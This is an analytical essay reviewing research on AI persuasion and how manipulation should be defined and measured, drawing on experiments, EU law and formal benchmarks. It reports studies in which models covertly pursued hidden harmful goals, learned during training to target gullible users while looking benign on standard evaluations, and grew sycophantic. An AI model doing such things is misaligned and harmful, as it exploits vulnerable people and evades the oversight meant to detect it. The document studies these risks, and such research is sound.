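To test tailoring, researchers have to randomly assign people to tailored or untailored messages. Early results conflicted. In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported that messages GPT wrote to suit people's personalities were consistently more persuasive than generic ones. The same year, Hackenburg and Margetts found mixed gains from political microtargeting, or tailoring messages to people's personal characteristics, because the generic messages were already persuasive.

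*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) then found that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive in live debates. Its 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Compared with a human opponent who lacked this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% with the information (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) and by 22% without it (−16% to 77%). The direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 was only just significant (p = 0.04). That comparison is needed because, as with the familiarity groups, one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish a difference.

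Argyle and colleagues, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found little evidence that tailored messages or interactive conversations were much more persuasive than a single generic message. The study tested two popular ideas about why messages persuade, which PsyPost explains in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). One is that messages work better when they suit the recipient's traits or values, and the other is that attitudes change more durably when people have to think hard.

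In the Polish election experiment by Lin and colleagues, removing personalisation reduced the 9.9-point gap in candidate preference by 1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9. The experiment therefore detected no benefit from personalisation, but personalisation could still have accounted for more than half of the gap. Removing facts and evidence had a much clearer effect, reducing the gap by 7.7 points (3.7 to 11.8).

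*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) notes that a post-hoc analysis of Lin and colleagues' other experiments ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. That analysis presumably compared conversations that happened to use more personalisation with those that used less. People who reveal more about themselves may give a model more to personalise with and also be more open to changing their minds, which would make personalisation look effective even if it did nothing.

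In their own experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring could make an assistant less persuasive. They told 407 people about a fictional city's flood barriers and showed them an expert recommendation, then had an assistant argue against it using the same prepared arguments for everyone. Some people got explanations that openly referred to their work, studies or hobbies, and some got a warm tone with praise and emojis. The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring and warmth each reduced persuasion, but combining them restored it. Tailoring is obvious when an assistant announces that it will explain flood barriers through someone's hobby, so a subtler version might work better.

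Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, suggest that one reason for the mixed results is that tailoring can change a message's content as well as its style. In their first study, GPT-4 wrote advertisements for smartwatches and flu vaccination to suit people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Of the four combinations of trait and topic, only the vaccine messages for conscientious people worked as expected. The smartwatch message for open people described the watch as a "timepiece of art" and included little about its functions, which the message for less open people emphasised. When the researchers fixed the main content and varied only the style, people preferred messages that matched their personality across several traits and topics.

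However, Xu and colleagues asked people in the first study to say which of two messages was more persuasive. Someone can prefer one advertisement to another without either changing their mind. These results are therefore better evidence of which messages people prefer than of shifts in their beliefs.

Small samples probably explain some of the disagreement too. If tailoring adds 2 points and shifts have a standard deviation of 17, a study needs about 1,100 people per version to detect the gain. Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates for each version of GPT-4.

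### Can a model predict who will move?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* introduces PUPPET, a framework and dataset for studying AI systems that steer people toward a hidden goal. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. They then exchanged 5 to 10 messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. The researchers randomly assigned the model a harmful hidden goal, a beneficial one or none, and varied whether it used the person's profile. With a lonely user, the harmful goal might be to make the person dependent on the chatbot. A harmful goal roughly doubled the odds of a shift toward the harmful belief.

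Belief shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points and a median near zero, so there was a lot of variation to predict. The researchers asked four language models to predict each person's second rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating. They then repeated the test with the person's demographics, personality scores, values and attitudes to AI added. These are the correlations between predicted and actual shifts:

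| Model | Without the profile | With the profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The profile noticeably helped only DeepSeek. Personality may still matter to persuasion. The models already had everything the person wrote in the conversation, which may reveal more about that person's reactions than a personality score does. The models may also be bad at using such scores.

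Even with a correlation of 0.46, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing the average shift for everyone. Its typical error was 20.0 points (the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight), compared with about 22 for that guess. Llama without the profile did hardly better than the guess. Part of GPT-4o's correlation may also come from regression to the mean. If first ratings have a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.8, as assumed earlier, regression to the mean alone creates a correlation of about 0.23 between the actual shift and a prediction based only on the first rating. A simple formula that uses only the first rating would therefore be a useful benchmark.

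Reading a finished conversation is also a different task from picking targets. A participant may write "you've convinced me" in the last message, which makes the prediction easy but comes too late to help anyone choose whom to persuade. To test targeting, the models would have to predict before the conversation, and researchers would have to check the predictions by comparing treated and control groups, as in the last step of a causal forest.

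The study also scored every conversation using prompts from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift (between −0.05 and 0.04), and the ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The study measured size by the absolute shift, which counts noise as change, so the true relationships could be somewhat stronger. The detectors also have a different purpose, since a message's honesty doesn't determine whether it persuades. Even so, a low score is poor evidence that a conversation didn't change someone's beliefs.

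### The case that persuasion moves most groups equally

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that when people in different groups get the same information, their opinions usually move in the same direction and by similar amounts. Democrats and Republicans may start far apart on a tax cut, but a good argument for it moves both toward supporting it. If this is right, backlash is rare, and sorting people by party or age does little to find the persuadable ones. Salvi and colleagues note that critics have raised a similar objection to microtargeting, which relies on groups responding differently.

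Much of the AI evidence supports Coppock. In the conspiracy experiments, politics, religiosity, race and age didn't reliably predict how far people moved, and even the least movable quarter moved a sizeable amount. In the Canadian election experiment, the gap between the arms averaged 10 points, and it was only 1.1 points larger (−1.5 to 3.7) among people who initially favoured Pierre Poilievre by one standard deviation more. In the US, the average gap was 2.9 points and the corresponding difference was 0.8, which was statistically significant (p = 0.038) and isn't trivial relative to the average.

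The best evidence for an exception is that people who trust AI more seem to be moved more. If the average swing in the conspiracy experiments was about 28 points, the estimates imply a swing of about 33 for people one standard deviation above average in trust and 23 for people one standard deviation below. Both groups move in the same direction, so they differ in degree. Trust in AI is also an attitude to the persuader, while the parallel-persuasion thesis is mainly about groups, such as parties, that differ in their attitudes to the issue.

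Conversations with AI don't test the original thesis, because people don't all receive the same information. A model can give sceptics and supporters different facts. Equal effects could therefore mean that the groups are equally persuadable, or that the model used a different argument that worked for each. To tell which, researchers would need to give some people in every group a fixed message and others a conversation. Equal group averages also don't rule out large differences within each group, which researchers may miss if they measure the wrong characteristics.

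### Who is missing from online samples

A study can't find that a group is unusually persuadable if too few of its participants belong to that group. Costello and colleagues recruited Americans through an online marketplace and allowed only desktop or laptop computers, which excluded people who go online only by phone. Participants had to pass attention checks and describe a theory clearly enough for a language model to classify them as uncertain. This screening improves the data, but it probably excludes people who have trouble reading, writing or concentrating more often than others. The average age was 59 in the first two studies, and between 82% and 88% of participants in the first three studies were White.

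Other samples have different gaps. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues used psychology students with an average age of 22. In the first study by Xu and colleagues, 96% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported a history of psychiatric disorder. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 72% of participants used AI frequently or daily.

If frequent users are harder to persuade, a sample with too many of them will underestimate the average effect. Suppose a conversation moves frequent users 8 points and everyone else 12. The average would be 9.1 points in a sample with 72% frequent users, but 10.4 in a population with 40%. Researchers can correct this by giving underrepresented groups more weight, provided that the members who took part respond like those who didn't. Weighting can't correct for people who are absent altogether, such as those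 in a mental health crisis or without the skills to complete a survey.

A study of a general sample will probably fail to detect a small vulnerable group. If 1 in 100 people is extremely persuadable, a study of 1,000 will include about ten of them, five in each arm. Researchers could estimate the effect on those ten only if they already knew which characteristic to look for, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 10 points. If the conversation moved these people by 40 points and everyone else by 8, the average effect would be 8.3 points instead of 8. Researchers who suspect that a particular group is at risk therefore need to recruit its members deliberately, with appropriate safeguards.

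## Deciding whose beliefs a definition of manipulation should model

Recruiting members of a vulnerable group can show how much an AI persuades them, but not whether it manipulates them, because that depends on how manipulation is defined. Most definitions refer to what happens in a person's mind without specifying which person, and the choice of person can determine whether an AI system passes or fails a test.

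### What the definitions leave open

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls a language model's communication manipulative if a person's response benefits the model and the model got that response by bypassing the person's rational deliberation, putting them in a faulty mental state, or pressuring them with a penalty for not complying. A response benefits the model if it helps the model score well on its training objective. The definition doesn't require the model to intend anything or the person to be harmed. Kenton and colleagues admit that it is broad enough to include a joke that briefly misleads its audience.

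The same message can bypass one person's deliberation and not another's. For example, a warning that an offer ends at midnight might panic one reader and leave another indifferent. The definition mentions only "the human", which is clear enough when judging a past conversation, but a developer testing a model before release has no particular human to consider.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that a definition of manipulation could include, without proposing a single definition: the AI's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. Covertness and harm both depend on the person being influenced. A frequent user may notice flattery that a newcomer takes as sincere. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened to the person otherwise. Their starting beliefs are a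 poor baseline for this comparison, because people also change their minds without being manipulated.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative outputs as those likely to change or reinforce people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to undermine their decision-making. But an output can be unlikely to have this effect on a randomly chosen user and almost certain to have it on some users. El-Sayed and colleagues say that rational persuasion has to suit its audience, so an argument in technical terms the listener can't understand doesn't qualify, but they don't say which audience a developer should assume.

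Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments build on this definition. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues in the model's messages regardless of how any reader reacted, and their odds ratios describe whole groups. They did not study highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people, which they leave to future work.

### One case, four standards

Suppose an AI moves 95% of its users by 2 points and the other 5% by 45 points. The average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 45, or about 4 points. A regulator investigates whenever the relevant shift is at least 10 points. The result depends on whose beliefs count:

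| Whose beliefs count | Relevant shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | 4 points | No investigation |
| The actual individual | 2 points for most users, 45 for the rest | Investigation of the 5% |
| The most vulnerable identifiable group | 19 points, if 40% of the group move 45 | Investigation of the group |
| The person as the AI represents them | 31 points among users the AI considers easy to move, if it is right about two-thirds of them | Investigation of the targeting |

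Using the average person lets developers measure an average effect before release with a modest sample, and they don't have to answer for reactions nobody could have foreseen. The average also suits worries about elections, where a small shift in everyone can matter. But it can't distinguish this AI, which moved one user in twenty by 45 points, from one that moves everybody by 4. Lowering the threshold to 4 would trigger an investigation of both but still wouldn't reveal the large shifts in a few users.

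Modelling the actual individual's beliefs best fits the ordinary meaning of manipulation, since manipulation always happens to a particular person. This standard also suits personalised messages. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who points out that asking how a reasonable person would react no longer works when an advert targets one individual at one moment of the day. But nobody can observe the effect on an individual. If noise in the belief shifts has a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier examples, about 330 of every 1,000 users will appear to move at least 10 points toward the AI's side, though about 280 of those really moved only 2 points.

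Testing vulnerable groups avoids this problem, because researchers can estimate a group's average effect, and developers can reasonably be expected to think about children or people in a crisis. But the test only works if enough of the group is at risk. In this example, the group's average reaches 10 points only if at least 19% of its members move 45 points, almost four times the share among all users. If researchers tested people over 70 and 10% of them moved that far, the average would be 6 points and the regulator would not act.

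Researchers also don't know which groups to test. Greater trust in AI is the best-supported predictor of larger shifts so far, but it is far from reliable for identifying the 5%. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's compliance varied with how a model framed its message, for instance by claiming authority or urgency, even on comparable tasks. Vulnerability may therefore depend on the situation as much as on the person. Someone who is hard to fool about investments might be easy to fool in the month after a divorce. Treating everyone in a group as gullible is also insulting, and it could lead developers to withhold good arguments from people who would weigh them sensibly.

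A regulator could instead look at how the AI represents its user. This comes closest to what makes targeting sinister, because an AI that works out that someone is lonely and uses that knowledge does something worse than one that happens to upset a lonely person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours personalisation, warns that a model familiar with a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could design its appeals around them. Researchers can look for this without examining the model's internals, by changing one detail about a user and checking whether the advice changes.

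However, an AI can shift someone's belief by 45 points without having represented them as vulnerable, and that shift would not count as manipulation under this standard. The AI may also misjudge the person. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, language models that read a whole conversation predicted belief shifts only slightly better than guessing the average. Some adjustments to a person are also legitimate. El-Sayed and colleagues consider it part of rational persuasion to give someone with a history of burnout reasons for taking a break that fit their history.

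### How training can teach a model to target a minority

A model can learn to target vulnerable users even if its developers never intended it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told an AI therapist that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rated the AI positively when it encouraged them to give in, while the rest rewarded sound advice.

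The researchers gave each user a short background, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could respond in opposite ways to two users whose descriptions differed only in these traits. The model also learned to target gameable users when the backgrounds differed in other ways, so the backgrounds didn't have to suggest gullibility.

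This is a serious problem for the average-person standard. If a model harms all of the 2% and nobody else, an evaluator who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples during training could even improve the scores of models that still behaved harmfully in the therapy setting. A good average result therefore can't rule out targeting, because a model that targets a small minority will behave well with almost everyone else.

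Williams and colleagues note that a model trained on feedback from paid annotators usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A test on average people is better suited to finding those. Users reveal more about themselves, so a model trained on their feedback can learn a different trick for each kind of user. All the users in this study were simulated, so it shows what a model can learn in training but doesn't measure how many real people would reward it for harming them.

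Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when a model can't observe what its users want. They trained a version of the language model Qwen2.5 on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of them who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were to blame. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

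Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this share almost unchanged. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model became more likely to side with posters whether or not they were at fault, though it was no worse at distinguishing between the two groups. Asking for honesty didn't measurably help. The share rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 among those who made no request.

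When users' goals were visible during training, the model mostly targeted users who wanted validation, as in Williams and colleagues' study. It sided with these users at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and sided less often than before with other posters who were at fault.

A test on average users can detect a general rise like the one with hidden goals if it measures the right thing. Standard sycophancy and empathy tests missed the rise, partly because one counted any warm reply as validating, even if it also pointed out the poster's fault. With visible goals, averaging even the right measure across users could hide large changes. If the share rose from 34% to 96% for a quarter of users and fell by 20 points for the rest, the overall rate would rise by less than 1 point. Evaluators therefore need to compare users with different goals and traits, including traits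 the model can infer from a conversation.

### When a large shift is reasonable

We can't tell from any of the four standards whether 45 points is too much. In the earlier job-training example, the same ten failures moved Ana from 80 to 40 but moved Ben only to 73, because he had seen far more cases. Both weighed the evidence correctly. The 5% who moved 45 points may also have had weak priors and seen good evidence. Under a 10-point threshold, giving them that evidence would count as manipulation, but frightening Ben into moving 9 points would not.

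The rational benchmark is the belief a given person would reach by weighing the same evidence well from their own prior. We can then measure manipulation by how far the AI takes someone past it:

departure = *s* × (second rating − rational benchmark)

As before, *s* is +1 or −1 depending on the AI's side, so a positive departure means that the person ended further toward the AI's side than the evidence justified. Here are four people, with two invented ones added to Ana and Ben:

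| Person | AI's side | First rating | Rational benchmark | Second rating | Direction-aligned shift | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Against | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Ben | Against | 80 | 73 | 60 | 20 | 13 |
| Cara | For | 50 | 40 | 52 | 2 | 12 |
| Dan | For | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Ana moved the furthest but shows no departure from her benchmark. Cara hardly moved, but the evidence should have made her more doubtful, and the AI talked her out of that doubt. This approach applies the definition to the actual individual, because the benchmark starts from that person's own prior. Averages and group comparisons then provide evidence about individuals whose benchmarks nobody can observe exactly.

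### Which evidence counts

Manipulation can consist entirely of true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real recent plane crashes to discourage you from flying. If the benchmark used only the evidence the AI chose to present, selective honesty would never count as manipulation.

Suppose the AI had records of 100 job-training participants, of whom 75 found work, and showed Ana only ten failures. She took them as a fair sample and lowered her estimate to 40. If she had known that the AI had searched 100 records for failures, she would have learned only that there were at least ten, and her estimate should have fallen to about 76. If she had seen all 100 records, it should have fallen to about 75. She reasoned correctly from what she was told, but her estimate ended up some 35 points lower than it would have after an honest account. The benchmark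 therefore has to account for how the AI selected its evidence and what relevant evidence it withheld.

This matters most for someone who already believes a falsehood as strongly as the scale allows. Dan starts at 100 and asks the AI about the claim. The AI has strong evidence against it but tells him he is right, so his belief shift is zero. A control group that chatted about cats would probably also stay near 100, so comparing Dan with it would show no effect either. To find the harm, researchers would need a comparison group that got an honest answer. The at-fault posters in Zhang and colleagues' tests could be in Dan's position, since many may already have thought they were right, and the model's reply would have kept them from learning they were wrong.

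Dan's benchmark is also hard to calculate, because a rating of 100 doesn't show exactly how sure he is. Taken literally, it means complete certainty, which no evidence can change under Bayes's rule. If his real belief was 99.5%, evidence 300 times more likely if the claim is false should bring him down to 40%. If it was 99.9%, the same evidence should bring him down only to 77%. His departure would be 60 points in the first case and 23 in the second, even though his two ratings are the same in both cases.

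### Measuring the benchmark

To calculate someone's benchmark, researchers need their first belief, its strength, and how much the evidence should count. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers a way to measure strength. It asked people how much they expected an AI to get right, and what they would believe after seeing it give a single correct or a single incorrect answer. The further apart those two answers are, the weaker the prior. In the terms of the earlier example,

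*N* = 1/(difference between the two answers) − 1

where *N* is the number of cases the belief is worth and the difference is a proportion. Ana should say 81.8% after one more success and 72.7% after one more failure. The difference is 0.091, so *N* is 10. Ben's two answers should differ by only about 1 point, which gives an *N* of 100. A regression of the actual changes on the changes that Bayes's rule prescribes then shows whether people move too little (a slope below 1) or too much (a slope above 1).

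This works when the evidence is a series of right and wrong answers. In a conversation about immigration or a conspiracy theory, there is no agreed number for how much an argument should count, and two sensible people may trust a source to different degrees. The measurement also has to be precise. If Ben gave a gap of 2 points instead of 1, his *N* would drop from 100 to 49, and few people can place a slider that exactly.

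People also depart from Bayes's rule when nobody is manipulating them. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment on guessing ages, participants with extreme estimates moved much too far after a bare recommendation from an AI. A departure alone therefore doesn't prove manipulation, and researchers also have to show that the AI's methods caused it.

A randomised comparison can isolate the effect of a manipulative tactic without measuring anyone's prior. Researchers could have the AI give two groups the same facts, but also use flattery or false urgency with one of them. Random assignment gives the groups similar priors and similar reasoning errors, so their average benchmarks should be the same. Any difference in their average second ratings comes from the flattery or urgency. To test selective evidence, researchers could compare a one-sided selection with a full account. Both designs estimate averages,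 so they would still need to include people from the groups most likely to be at risk.

The main objection to the benchmark is that it judges manipulation by the beliefs people end up with. Kenton and colleagues discuss graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may bypass a smoker's deliberation. If the smoker had underestimated the risk, the pictures could bring their belief closer to the benchmark. Akbulut and colleagues would still count bypassing someone's reasoning as a harm in itself. Attempts at manipulation can also fail. In Akbulut and colleagues' policy experiments, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less movement toward the model's side, though this doesn't show that the appeals caused resistance.

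Both kinds of evidence are therefore necessary. A departure shows that the influence distorted someone's beliefs, and the messages show how the AI tried to do this. A developer can forbid false urgency without first finding out whether it works. But counting suspicious phrases would miss the selective use of accurate records that misled Ana, which only a comparison with an honest account would reveal.

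### Whose mind the law considers

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that cause the average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024). This consumer is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", so the standard describes an idealised person rather than the statistical average of real shoppers.

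The directive also protects vulnerable consumers. Under Article 5(3), if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group, courts judge it from the viewpoint of an average member of that group. The group must be particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, in a way the trader could reasonably foresee. This rule would help the 5% who moved 45 points only if they shared such a characteristic. If an AI identified them one by one from their messages, a court might have no group to consider.

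In November 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Compass Banca, a case about a lender that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The court held that cognitive biases can affect the average consumer's decisions, but that a risk of bias doesn't necessarily mean a practice distorts behaviour, according to *IPPT's summary of the judgment, CJEU* (2025). Hinrichs and De Hert, in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call this a cautious update. The court did not fundamentally change the model of an informed, rational consumer, which critics had said ignores the power that companies have over people online.

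The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers the manipulation of actual people as well as groups. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the prohibition can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for models like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which learned to target people without being told to.

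Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Loneliness, gullibility and high trust in AI aren't on that list, so the people an AI can most easily persuade may fall outside it. Article 5(1)(a) could still protect them, but a regulator would have to show a prohibited technique, impaired decision-making, distorted behaviour and significant harm, not just a 45-point belief shift.

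The *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, say, for example, that the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should take proportionate measures before putting it on the market, such as safe design, technical safeguards and restrictions on use. The guidelines are not binding, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. A provider that follows them has to anticipate effects on people it has never met, so it can't rely on examining individuals after the harm. The guidelines also confirm that the ban does not prevent scientific research into how people respond to manipulative AI. Providers would need such research to predict these effects.

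### Beliefs or actions

The AI Act's focus on behaviour raises the question of whether a definition of manipulation should model beliefs at all. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Across versions of the conversation, the effects on signing were uncorrelated with the effects on attitudes.

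Each data point was the average effect of one version, so this doesn't show that an individual's beliefs are unrelated to their actions. The correlations are also very uncertain because there were only 15 data points in the first study and 8 in the second. By a standard calculation, the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.6 and from about −0.6 to 0.8, respectively. The studies found no evidence that the most effective way to change attitudes is also the best way to get signatures, but they can't rule out a fairly strong link.

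Other results support a real difference between the effects on attitudes and on signing. Where participants said they had learned more, attitudes changed more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 across versions), but signing did not increase more. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. The researchers checked the limits of the attitude scale and concluded that they could not explain this difference. A definition of manipulation that considers only belief shifts would therefore tend to miss the people whose behaviour changed most.

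Neither a change in behaviour nor a change in belief proves manipulation. A supporter who signs after a useful reminder is acting on a view they already held. In the second study, giving facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, while letting the model combine every strategy, including emotional appeals and a gradual build-up of commitments, raised it by 23.7. Most of the effect therefore didn't require the more manipulative methods. However, the researchers told the models in all the persuasive conversations to hide that they were seeking a signature, so even the factual version was covert in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

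The rational benchmark can also be an action, the one a person would have taken after weighing the evidence well, given their own goals and the cost of acting. Researchers would then have to know what people want as well as what they believe. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people, after a change has happened, whether they approve of it. In a petition study, researchers could reveal the model's goal and methods, then let each person withdraw their signature. Some would leave it in place out of embarrassment or because the manipulation still influenced them, so the share who withdrew would underestimate how many had acted against their considered judgement.
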